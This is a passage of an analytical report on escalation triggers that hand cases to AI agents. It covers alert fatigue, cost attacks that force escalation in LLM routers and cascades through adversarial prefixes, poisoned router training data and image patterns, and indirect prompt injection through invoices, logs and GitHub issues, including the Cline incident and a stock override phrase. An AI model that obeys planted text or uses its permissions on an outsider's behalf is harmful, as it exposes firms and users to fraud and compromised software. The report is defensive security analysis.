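The share of alerts that were correct also depended heavily on the type of harmless run. When 2% of runs were attacks, 11.7% of the second detector's alerts were correct if the other runs were all ordinary, but only 3.9% were correct if the other runs were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A firm that tests its trigger on routine invoices may therefore get many more false alarms than it expects when suppliers send unusual but correct invoices.

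### Alert fatigue in security teams

Alert fatigue is the usual name for what happens when people receive more alerts than they can handle. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe analysts who can investigate only some of their alerts, which drives staff to leave and makes real incidents easier to overlook. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, offer a definition that a team can measure. Alert fatigue sets in when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the team can tolerate:

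- the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious
- the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift

Most of the evidence from security teams is analysts' own accounts of their work. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 in seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

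The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one interviewee's estimate. They conclude that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches something legitimate. For example, one company sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, and every sale set off an alarm.

This distinction also matters for invoices. If a firm has agreed to a supplier's price increase, a check for unusual amounts will fire correctly but needlessly on every invoice from that supplier. The firm can stop these alerts by recording the new prices, whereas a check that misreads amounts has to be fixed.

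The study can't show that false alarms made analysts miss attacks, because it didn't measure how well they judged alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, and cite an earlier study in which analysts didn't consider false alarms a major problem. Their best-known example of a missed alarm is the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Distrust of alarms may have been the reason, but one case can't establish that.

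The literature review *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (2025), by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, groups possible remedies by whether software replaces analysts, assists them or works jointly with them. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a few tested a system in a working security centre. They also cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

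### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Medicine has better data because clinical software records what doctors do with each alert. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 prescription alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of alert fatigue, because it includes alerts that doctors were right to override.

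Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring fatigue in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. Among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But the clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. These results suggest that too many alerts at once, and too many repeats, reduce responsiveness more than months of exposure do. The study was observational, so the drop in acceptance may partly reflect less useful reminders in the visits that produced many of them.

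A trigger can raise many false alarms and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch, as the original Epic Sepsis Model did. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. With a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63. Epic's newer version ranks patients better, but most of its alerts are still false alarms.

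### What changes when an agent receives the alerts

False alarms use up people's attention and reduce their trust. Axelsson expected a stream of mostly false alarms to "teach" security staff to ignore all alarms, but had to rely on studies of industrial plants because nobody had yet tested this in computer security. An agent that starts afresh on every case has no memory of earlier false alarms. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, and says there is "no obvious analogue" in a language model that keeps nothing between calls. The paper bases this on how such models work and did not set out to test it.

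An agent can still run out of money or time. Suppose the firm limits the agent to 300 runs a day and takes escalations in order of arrival. With 517 escalations, the agent reaches only 58% of them and never checks seven or eight of the 18 bad invoices. The cause isn't human fatigue, but the result is the first item in Ndichu and colleagues' definition, cases on which nobody makes a decision. An outsider could also create such a backlog on purpose.

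An agent may also acquire a habit of closing cases. In the example, 96.5% of the 517 invoices the agent receives are sound, so an agent that approved every invoice without checking it would be right that often. The agent in the example is right only 95% of the time, but it repairs 17 bad invoices. If the firm uses overall accuracy to pick its agent or adjust the prompt, it will favour an agent that approves everything.

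### Judging a stream of mostly harmless cases

A model that can see its earlier decisions may also lean towards the most common verdict among them. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 language models yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready for release. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. When 90% of the earlier answers were "yes", meaning that the item was fine, the models said "yes" about five percentage points more often than when the question came alone. Across all types of history, the shifts were larger on questions where a model's answer already varied between repeated runs.

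Lengthening the history beyond five answers generally made no difference. The exception was a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. In a follow-up on code review, its probability of answering "yes" rose by another 13 percentage points when a mostly "yes" history grew from 5 to 50 answers.

The results for other histories are harder to interpret. Temkit says that mostly "no" and evenly mixed histories pushed models towards "no". But under the paper's formula, the negative scores for these histories mean a shift away from "no", and in the follow-up, every history tested made "yes" more likely. The result for mostly "yes" histories doesn't have this problem and is the most relevant to a queue of mostly sound invoices.

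Leaning towards the common verdict is sometimes reasonable. If 96.5% of escalated invoices are sound, a doubtful one is probably sound too, and an agent that ignores this will misjudge more sound invoices. But an agent that learns the base rate from its own verdicts can reinforce its errors, because each bad invoice it approves makes bad invoices seem rarer. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item, which removes the influence of earlier verdicts.

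Telling a model the base rate may not help. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, used two models to screen studies for five literature reviews. The base rate, here the share of studies that were relevant, ranged from 2.9% to 53%. When the models screened one study at a time, giving them the true share changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, with no clear improvement. When Llama screened 20 studies at once, giving it the share changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

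Judging 20 studies together had a much larger effect, changing 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. Llama accepted more studies in batches than one at a time in the four reviews where relevant studies were a minority, but far fewer in the review where 53% were relevant. Hida and colleagues suggest that Llama may tend to accept a moderate share of each batch, though their experiment can't confirm this.

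That tendency, the opposite of a habit of closing cases, would produce more false alarms on a queue of rare errors. In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, batching corrected 29 of Llama's decisions and made 85 correct ones wrong. GPT-5-mini showed little change in either direction in the three reviews with the fewest relevant studies. The reviews also differed in subject, so the base rate may not explain the pattern. Neither Temkit nor Hida and colleagues tested agents that could look for further evidence.

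### Agents that sort security alerts

Security teams have begun to use agents to decide which alerts need a person's attention. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents that choose a procedure, gather evidence and reach a verdict. If any procedure calls for escalation, the system escalates. The reported false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools.

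That improvement is hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues describe the rate as an error rate among alerts the system judged harmless, which would normally mean missed attacks. They don't separately report the share of real attacks the system caught. For alerts that needed action, a combined measure of false alarms and misses improved from 0.66 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

CORTEX used 23,600 tokens and took 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent used 4,152 tokens and took 45 seconds. At those speeds, a centre with 10,000 alerts a day would need about 18 copies of CORTEX running around the clock, or about five of the single agent.

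Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, looked more closely at how agents miss attacks. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. All five used GPT-4.1 and could search the surrounding records. The best design was also the simplest. It made at most three searches before deciding, and it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst design missed 70.2%.

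The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design, which chose each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across all five designs, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 937 of those dismissals (82%) were correct. In a centre where attacks are rarer, a larger share of these dismissals would be correct, but the agents would still miss the same share of attacks.

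Asking an agent to check its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. Four of the five designs also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although people may never look at a dismissed alert again.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or its search was complete enough. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, passed 18.4% of all alerts to people and cost about $0.11 per alert.

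The extra agents may not explain most of that gain. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, AIDA's first agent alone and the full system each missed four. The first agent raised five false alarms, compared with one for the full system, but used less than a fifth of the tokens. The difference in overall performance was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The alerts were also unusually easy to separate. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, a few lines of code that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA, with no false alarms. This code would probably do worse elsewhere, because harmless visitors also cause web errors. In a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms.

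### The people who receive what the agents pass on

An agent that sorts alerts can still leave people with mostly false ones. In AIDA's main test, 18% of the alerts came from attacks, so 95% of those AIDA passed on were real. It wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If it kept that rate in a centre with 10,000 alerts a day, only one of them from an attack, people would receive about 118 alerts, and fewer than 1% would be real. Checking them at ten minutes each would take nearly 20 hours. That is far less work than checking all 10,000, but the share of real alerts would be below the 2% that Axelsson thought would make people stop caring. Tsegai and colleagues leave the effect on analysts' work to future research.

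A cautious agent may hardly reduce the work of reviewing alerts. Eilertsen and colleagues tested a system that searches logs and calls an alert malicious, benign or uncertain, leaving uncertain alerts to people. They ran it with four models, each 100 times on a period with an attack and 100 times on a period without one. In the period without an attack, the models wrongly reported an attack in only two of 400 runs, but answered "uncertain" in 172.

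GPT-5-mini detected the attack every time but was uncertain in all 100 runs without one, so people would have had to check every alert. An invoice agent that behaved this way would pass all 499 sound invoices to a clerk each day, which would take about 42 hours to check at five minutes each. The test covered only two periods of activity, so the repeated runs measure each model's consistency but don't show how it would handle varied alerts.

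Agents also ask people for permission to act, as in the Azure network system, or for a review of finished work, as at Stripe. People with approval fatigue approve such requests without really checking them. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Approval fatigue could explain that figure, but so could careful users whose agent rarely asks for anything harmful. To tell the two apart, a firm could slip known bad requests into a test system and count how many of them people approve.

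Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which takes less effort but can let a harmful action happen before anyone intervenes.

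## Forcing escalation to run up costs

In forced escalation, an outsider designs an input to cause a false alarm, so that the system passes the work to an expensive agent. The attack works even if the answer stays the same, because the victim still pays for the agent.

If all of the day's 10,000 invoices set off the trigger, the agent bill would rise from $335 to $5,000. An outsider can't alter other suppliers' invoices, but could produce the same bill by sending 9,330 junk invoices that each start an agent run. Sending them costs almost nothing, while each run costs the firm $0.50. Needlessly escalating a genuine, correct invoice costs the firm an average of $3.00, which includes the $0.50 fee and the cost of the agent's mistakes.

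For a fixed number of cases, the bill can grow only until the system escalates every case. The invoice trigger normally fires on 6.7% of invoices, so an attacker who controlled all of them could multiply the bill by about 15. If a system already escalates half its cases, an attacker could at most double its bill. The systems that save the most by escalating rarely are therefore the ones whose bills an attacker can multiply the most.

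Computer networks had this problem before language models did. In some networks, a switch forwards each packet of data according to a table, and sends any packet that matches no entry to a central controller, which is far slower. An attacker can flood the switch with packets from made-up addresses. None of them match, so the controller is soon too busy to handle genuine new connections. Neural networks that stop early on easy inputs have a similar weakness. Small changes to an image can keep the network's confidence too low to stop early, so it does the full computation.

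### Prefixes that mislead routers

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked routers that send difficult queries to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. They write that an attacker may want to inflate a company's costs or get the expensive model's answers at the cheap model's price. If a company charges a flat fee because it expects to use the cheap model for most queries, a user who always gets the expensive one receives more than they paid for.

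The attack puts a short nonsense string in front of the query. A search program finds the string by changing one piece at a time and keeping the changes that raise the router's estimate of difficulty. The search took about half an hour at most, and the same string then worked on new queries. Simply telling the router that the query was complex did not work well.

Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers on open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. They aimed to set each threshold so that about half of the queries went to the expensive model. When the attacker knew the router's internal workings, 88–100% of queries went to the expensive model, and none moved from it to the cheap one. The nonsense text rarely impaired the answers. With GPT-4 as the expensive model, accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

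An attacker who doesn't know the target router can build the string on a different router and then use it on the target. This worked less reliably. Even with a string tailored to each query, between 11% and 100% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model went to the expensive one, depending on the pair of routers and the type of question.

The team also tried 40 strings made for the open-source routers on commercial services, using 72 open-ended questions.

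- **Unify** normally sent 49% of the queries to the expensive model. The strings moved 79% to 91% of the others there and raised the total cost about 1.7 times.
- **NotDiamond** already sent 82% to the expensive model, and the strings moved only 15% to 21% of the rest.
- **OpenRouter** normally sent 96% to a cheap model. Nine of the 40 strings moved every query to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the others had no effect.

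An attacker who can see which model answered needs only one working string, so nine in 40 is enough. The cost increases also fit the limit described above, since OpenRouter escalated least and had the largest increase.

A sudden rise in escalations doesn't prove an attack. When Shafran and colleagues applied thresholds set on ordinary chat queries to the multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the routers sent about 98% of these questions to the expensive model without any attack.

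One possible defence is to reject queries with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. For one router, this caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. The researchers then changed their search for strings to favour those with ordinary perplexity, and the same filter caught none of the queries altered with one such string. The new strings were somewhat less effective, but in every test they still moved at least half of the queries that would have gone to the cheaper model.

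A router could also set a separate threshold for each user and tighten it for those whose queries often go to the expensive model. This could penalise people who ask hard questions, and it requires a history for each user. Attackers can avoid building a history by opening new accounts, even one per query. This tactic would be harder to use against a firm that accepts invoices only from suppliers it has vetted.

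### Poisoned training data

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, studied attacks on routers in operation and during training. For routers in operation, they had GPT-4o look for wording that was common in queries the routers classified as difficult, then put generic phrases of this kind in front of simple queries. The phrases were ordinary English, so they would be hard for a perplexity filter to detect.

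With these phrases, a router that compares each query with similar past ones sent 30% of simple queries to the expensive model. A router based on a simple statistical model sent 37%, and one based on a language model sent 69%, or 76.5% when the attacker knew its internal workings. These rates overstate the attack's effect because they include simple queries that would have gone to the expensive model anyway.

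The training attack by Lin and colleagues relies on some routers learning from public websites where visitors compare chatbot answers. An attacker could submit ratings there for queries containing a rare phrase and always favour the expensive model. A router trained on those ratings would learn to treat queries containing the phrase as difficult. The researchers simulated this by adding a phrase to 10% of the simple training queries and changing their labels.

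Afterwards, the statistical router sent 86% of test queries containing the phrase to the expensive model, and the language model router sent 98%. On normal queries, the routers' accuracy fell by only 0.2% and 4.8%, so routine testing might miss the change. The router that compares queries with past ones has no trained parameters, and the phrase worked on it at most 1.3% of the time.

Lin and colleagues' conclusion that routers without training are the most robust holds for their poisoning test, but not for attacks designed for such a router. Strings that Shafran and colleagues built for the same type of router moved 90% to 100% of the queries bound for the cheaper model to the more expensive one.

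The poisoning test also assumes that the attacker can supply a large share of the simple examples, which may be difficult on a busy public site. This could be easier at a firm that retrains its invoice trigger on escalated cases, if one supplier accounts for many of those cases. The supplier could put the same harmless remark on every faulty invoice, and the trigger might learn to escalate any invoice with that remark.

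### Attacks that need only the router's choices

In *Route to Rome Attack* (2026), Tang, Yan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see only which model the router chose. Commercial services often reveal this so that customers can check their bills. The attacker sends the router 120 queries and uses the router's choices to train an imitation, which combines several open-source routers with a small new one. The attacker then searches on the imitation for a string to add to the end of any query to force escalation. The 120 queries to OpenRouter cost $0.98.

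The table shows the average share of queries that went to expensive models across six question sets, three of which the attacker had not used to prepare the string.

| Router | Normal queries | With "Let's think step by step" | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM-BERT | 40% | 52% | 89% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 65% | 87% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 79% | 94% |
| RouteLLM-MF | 56% | 54% | 95% |
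| OpenRouter | 27% | 42% | 74% |

A stock phrase that anyone could type did as well as the optimised string on P2L and accounted for about a third of the increase on OpenRouter, so some forced escalation needs no technical skill.

The OpenRouter average is uncertain because the share of normal queries that went to expensive models varied enormously between runs on three of the six sets, which makes it hard to say how much the attack added. The results were steadier on RouterArena, a set the attacker had not used, where the share rose from 25% to 93% and the cost per token nearly tripled. On another set, ArenaHard, the share rose only from 57% to 61%, which could be chance.

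Tang and colleagues also tried the attack on GPT-5-Auto, the setting in which OpenAI's chat service chooses between a quick answer and longer reasoning. The service does not reveal its choice, so they used strings made for OpenRouter and looked for indirect signs of success. They asked 50 questions with and without a string, and a language model judge preferred the answer to the altered question 64% of the time. If the string had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 15. The answers also became closer in style to those from the reasoning mode, and in one example the reasoning time rose from zero to 51 seconds. These results suggest the attack can work on GPT-5-Auto, but they don't establish how often or at what cost.

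Hiding whether code or an agent handled a case may not protect the system, because code replies so much faster that the sender can often tell from the response time.

### Making a cascade doubt itself

A cascade calls the expensive model only when the cheap one answers with low confidence, so an attacker has to lower the cheap model's confidence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forced Deferral* by adding a patterned border to images. Each cascade they attacked used a small and a large model from the Gemma 4 or Qwen3-VL family to answer multiple-choice questions about images.

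The attacker needs the probabilities that the small model, or a related one, assigns to possible words, but doesn't need to know how the cascade measures confidence or what threshold it uses. The attacker searches for an image border that makes the small model spread its probability over more words while ranking them in roughly the same order. This lowers several kinds of confidence score. The rest of the image is slightly shrunk but otherwise unchanged, so the large model can still answer.

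On one set of questions, the border lowered the average probability that the small Gemma model gave its chosen answer from 0.87 to 0.04. Two other measures of confidence fell by less. At most threshold settings, nearly every image with the border went to the large model, even when the threshold was meant to send only a small share. A border made with one set of questions also worked on two others.

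The attacker also got more accurate answers. With a threshold meant to send 10% of images to the large model, the Gemma cascade's accuracy on the MMBench questions rose from 74% to 90%. The operator paid for the improvement, since the large model now handled almost everything.

Ordinary image damage doesn't have this effect. Blurring the images barely changed how many went to the large model. In the tests by Mitra and colleagues, damaged images made a cascade escalate less, because the small model became wrongly confident. A firm that tests its trigger only with noise and poor scans could therefore expect escalations to fall when image quality drops, and be unprepared for an attacker who makes them rise.

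Liu and colleagues tried to remove the pattern by compressing the images, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. Compression worked best but didn't restore normal behaviour. They did not try cropping, although the pattern is a plainly visible border covering about 14% of the image. Cropping would probably stop this version of the attack, but it could also remove text near the edge of an invoice, and an attacker might move the pattern elsewhere.

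The attack could affect a firm that uses a neural network to read invoices and calls an agent when the network's confidence is low. A supplier could put the pattern on an emailed invoice. A paper invoice would be harder to exploit because printing and scanning change the pixels.

### Detecting altered queries

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three earlier attacks on four open-source routers and built a detector for the attacks. On school mathematics questions, an attacker who could see the router's scores moved 86% to 99% of the cheap queries to the expensive model, and an attacker who could see nothing of the router moved 41% to 90%. The second range may be too high, because the researchers chose that attack's wording using the same four routers they then attacked.

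Their detector, RerouteGuard, uses a small neural network to compare each new query with four ordinary ones. It blocks the query if the network classifies it as a different kind from most of them. This takes about nine milliseconds. The detector was at least 99% accurate in every test, including on the attacks written in ordinary English. A perplexity filter caught none of those attacks.

The test strings were new, but they all came from the same three attack methods as the training examples. The results therefore don't show how well the detector would recognise a new method, such as the one in *Route to Rome Attack*.

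Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence and searched for strings that would both mislead the router and get past the detector. When the attackers could see only the detector's score, none of their altered queries reached the expensive model. When they knew the detector's internal workings, 26% to 32% got through, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. The first result is encouraging, but it comes from one search method with one fixed balance between misleading the router and evading the detector, and a more persistent attacker might do better. A firm that uses the detector should at least keep the detector's internal workings secret.

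The detector's false alarms could be a bigger problem than the attacks it misses. The paper gives the average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Even at 2.5%, if one query in 1,000 is an attack, about 96% of the queries the detector blocks will be legitimate. It also wrongly flagged about 4% of the difficult but legitimate queries, which most need the expensive model. Sending suspicious queries to the cheap model would do less harm than blocking them, and would still keep attackers from using the expensive one.

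### Spending caps

A firm can limit the damage by capping the number of agent runs. With a cap of 1,000 runs a day, the daily agent bill can't exceed $500, however many junk invoices arrive. For this to work, the firm also has to limit the length of each run, because an input that starts an agent may also prolong the run.

But junk invoices can use up the cap before the agent gets to genuine problems. Suppose the code settles any invoice the agent can't take, just as it would without a trigger. The firm normally needs 670 of the 1,000 runs the cap allows each day. If 1,000 junk invoices arrive first thing in the morning, the agent uses all the day's runs on them, and the code makes all 200 wrong payments. The day costs $10,500 instead of $3,010. Without a cap, the same junk would have added only $500.

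The table shows what happens if the junk arrives evenly through the day, the agent takes cases in order of arrival, and nobody pays the junk invoices.

| Junk invoices | Bad invoices that the cap keeps from the agent | Daily cost with the cap | Daily cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $3,010 | $3,010 |
| 330 | 0 | $3,175 | $3,175 |
| 1,000 | 72 | $6,110 | $3,510 |
| 5,000 | 148 | $9,210 | $5,510 |
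| 20,000 | 171 | $10,150 | $13,010 |

In this example, the cap saves money only if more than about 14,000 junk invoices arrive in a day. Below that, it loses more than it saves, because an agent run costs $0.50 and saves much more than that on the average genuine escalation. The cap would look better if runs cost more or errors cost less. The firm may still want a cap, set well above normal demand, to protect against a flood far larger than any in the table. With a cap of 5,000 runs, 1,000 junk invoices wouldn't stop any genuine escalation from reaching the agent, and the bill still couldn't exceed $2,500.

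A cap for each supplier prevents one sender from using up the whole budget. If each supplier can cause at most 20 runs a day, an attacker needs 50 supplier accounts to use up 1,000 runs. But an honest supplier can also exceed its cap. If a large supplier changes its invoice format and 1,000 of its invoices fail a check, the agent will review only 20 of them that day, and some of the rest may contain real errors.

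The firm could also have the agent take the most valuable cases first instead of working in order of arrival. But the sender of a junk invoice can write any amount on it, so this helps only if the code ranks cases by something the sender can't invent, such as the value of a purchase order in the firm's own records.

### Triggers written as plain rules

Attackers of routers and cascades had to search for strings or patterns that would shift a learned score, but plain rules need no such search. If the invoice program calls an agent whenever it can't find an order number, anyone can start the agent by mistyping one. Attackers can often guess a condition that fires the trigger or learn it from an error message, and once they know one, they can meet it every time. The success rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks on plain rules would succeed.

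Shafran and colleagues see no reason to expect rule-based routers to resist attack better than learned ones. Triggers on ordinary code are probably even easier to attack, because many of them fire on the faults that are easiest to produce. The defences for routers also work poorly for these triggers. An invoice with a wrong digit in its order number looks like an honest mistake, so a perplexity filter or a detector trained on strange prefixes would find little to flag.

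Some rules are harder to trigger. An attacker must cause the same error at least ten times to make Sentry's repair agent start automatically. The tool-routing system calls a model only when no route remains, so an attacker must make every route fail.

Fixed rules have two advantages. They don't learn from examples, so an attacker can't poison them through training data unless the firm uses that data to rewrite them. They also show which condition failed, so the firm can choose a cheaper response to faults the sender can correct. For example, the code could return an invoice with an unknown order number, ask the supplier to check it, and call the agent only if the supplier confirms the number. A junk invoice would then trigger only an automatic email, unless the attacker replies to confirm the number. Honest suppliers whose numbering has changed would wait longer to be paid.

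## Forcing escalation to reach a privileged agent

An outsider may also force an escalation to exploit the agent's permissions, which can do far more damage than running up the bill. This attack rests on three premises:

- A stranger can make the trigger fire.
- The agent reads text that the stranger wrote.
- The agent has permissions that the stranger lacks.

Suppose a fraudster sends the firm an invoice in a real supplier's name, with an order number that doesn't exist. The lookup fails, so the trigger fires and the program gives the agent the invoice. A note on the invoice says the supplier has changed banks. Unlike the fraudster, the agent can edit the supplier's record. If it believes the note and changes the bank details, the firm's next payments to that supplier will go to the fraudster. The code would have ignored the note, because it reads only the order number and the amounts.

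If the three premises hold, the fraudster's text reaches the agent, but the attack succeeds only if the agent acts on it. Prompt injection means using text in a language model's input to replace the model's task with one the attacker chose. It is indirect if the text arrives in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or an invoice. Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) that a model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart.

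Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority tricks the program into using it on their behalf. Ordinary access checks don't stop this, because the agent has permission to change a bank account and so passes the supplier database's check.

### Errors that raise the alarm and plant the text

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes attacks on agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. According to the paper, such an agent can start when an alert fires (for example, because the number of failed web requests passes a limit), when a user files a ticket, or on a schedule to look for faults.

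When an alert starts the agent, an attacker can use the same requests to set off the alert and plant text in the logs the agent will read. Applications usually log failed requests with part of what the sender typed, such as the name of a user who doesn't exist, so a flood of bad requests does both. When a ticket starts the agent, the attacker chooses when to file it and what the complaint says. When the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker plants the text and waits for the next run.

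The planted text gives a false explanation of the errors and recommends a harmful repair. It might attribute them to an incompatible software version and suggest going back to an older one with a known security hole. Because the attacker also causes the errors, the attacker can make them fit the explanation.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three demonstration applications with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The alert went off when more than 100 requests failed within 60 seconds. The attacker had no special access and no inside knowledge of the system.

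| | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| **Application** | |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| **Agent design** | |
| ReAct | 91% |
| Flash | 89% |
| **Model** | |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| **All trials** | 90% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, so the figures measure wrong conclusions, not break-ins. A person who had to approve each repair might stop some of them. But the agents often added accurate details about the system to the false diagnosis, such as the exact software version, which would make it more convincing to a reviewer.

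The hotel application was the hardest to attack because it recorded only the web addresses of requests, whose encoding garbled the planted text. The table gives a success rate of 82% for this application, but the paper's separate count of failures implies 78%.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten cruder stock phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, in the configuration that was easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious about half the time. The false repairs probably worked because they looked like answers to the question the agent was investigating.

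Controlling the trigger may have helped the attacker, but it wasn't essential. With Flash and GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs (73%) when the agent ran on a schedule, and 82% of the time when an alert triggered it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Planted log text and newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and nobody appears to have repeated the full attack on current ones. The closest test is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which put harmful commands into realistic cloud logs and asked eight models to investigate and fix the problem. It had no trigger, so it covers only what happens once the agent reads the text. The test ran each model five times on each of 32 attacks and ten clean logs, and intercepted every command before it could run.

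| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command with clean logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
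| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column counts only exact copies of the planted command, so it can understate the attacker's influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack trials and none of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often when the logs were clean as when they contained planted text, so that text may not explain its overall rate.

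Nakibly and Babo tested more recent models on real attacks. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for instructions that people can't see on the page but agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents and replayed them on five models with simulated tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the hidden instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in eight cases (19%).

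The replay covered only one response per attack, so it could miss attacks that take several steps. The models that resisted also answered less often. Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 of the 43 cases and Opus 5.5 in 22, compared with 4 and 6 when the hidden text was removed. A firm that wants to spend less on each escalation may well choose a small, fast model like the one that failed.

### The Cline incident

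Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, a public bug report or request, on a public project. Many projects use workflows, programs that run automatically after events such as the opening of an issue. If the workflow calls an agent to sort the issue, all three premises can hold.

Cline is an open-source coding tool with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to respond to new issues, and any GitHub user could start it by opening one. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, is the main account of what followed. In a copy of the project, adnanthekhan put an instruction in the issue title, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, carried it out in every test.

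The agent had no credentials for publishing software, and Cline had restricted its access to GitHub. But the agent's workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published nightly test versions. An intruder who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would run them while it held credentials that could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

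adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply despite several further attempts, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version. It installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers but left Cline's main program file unchanged. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

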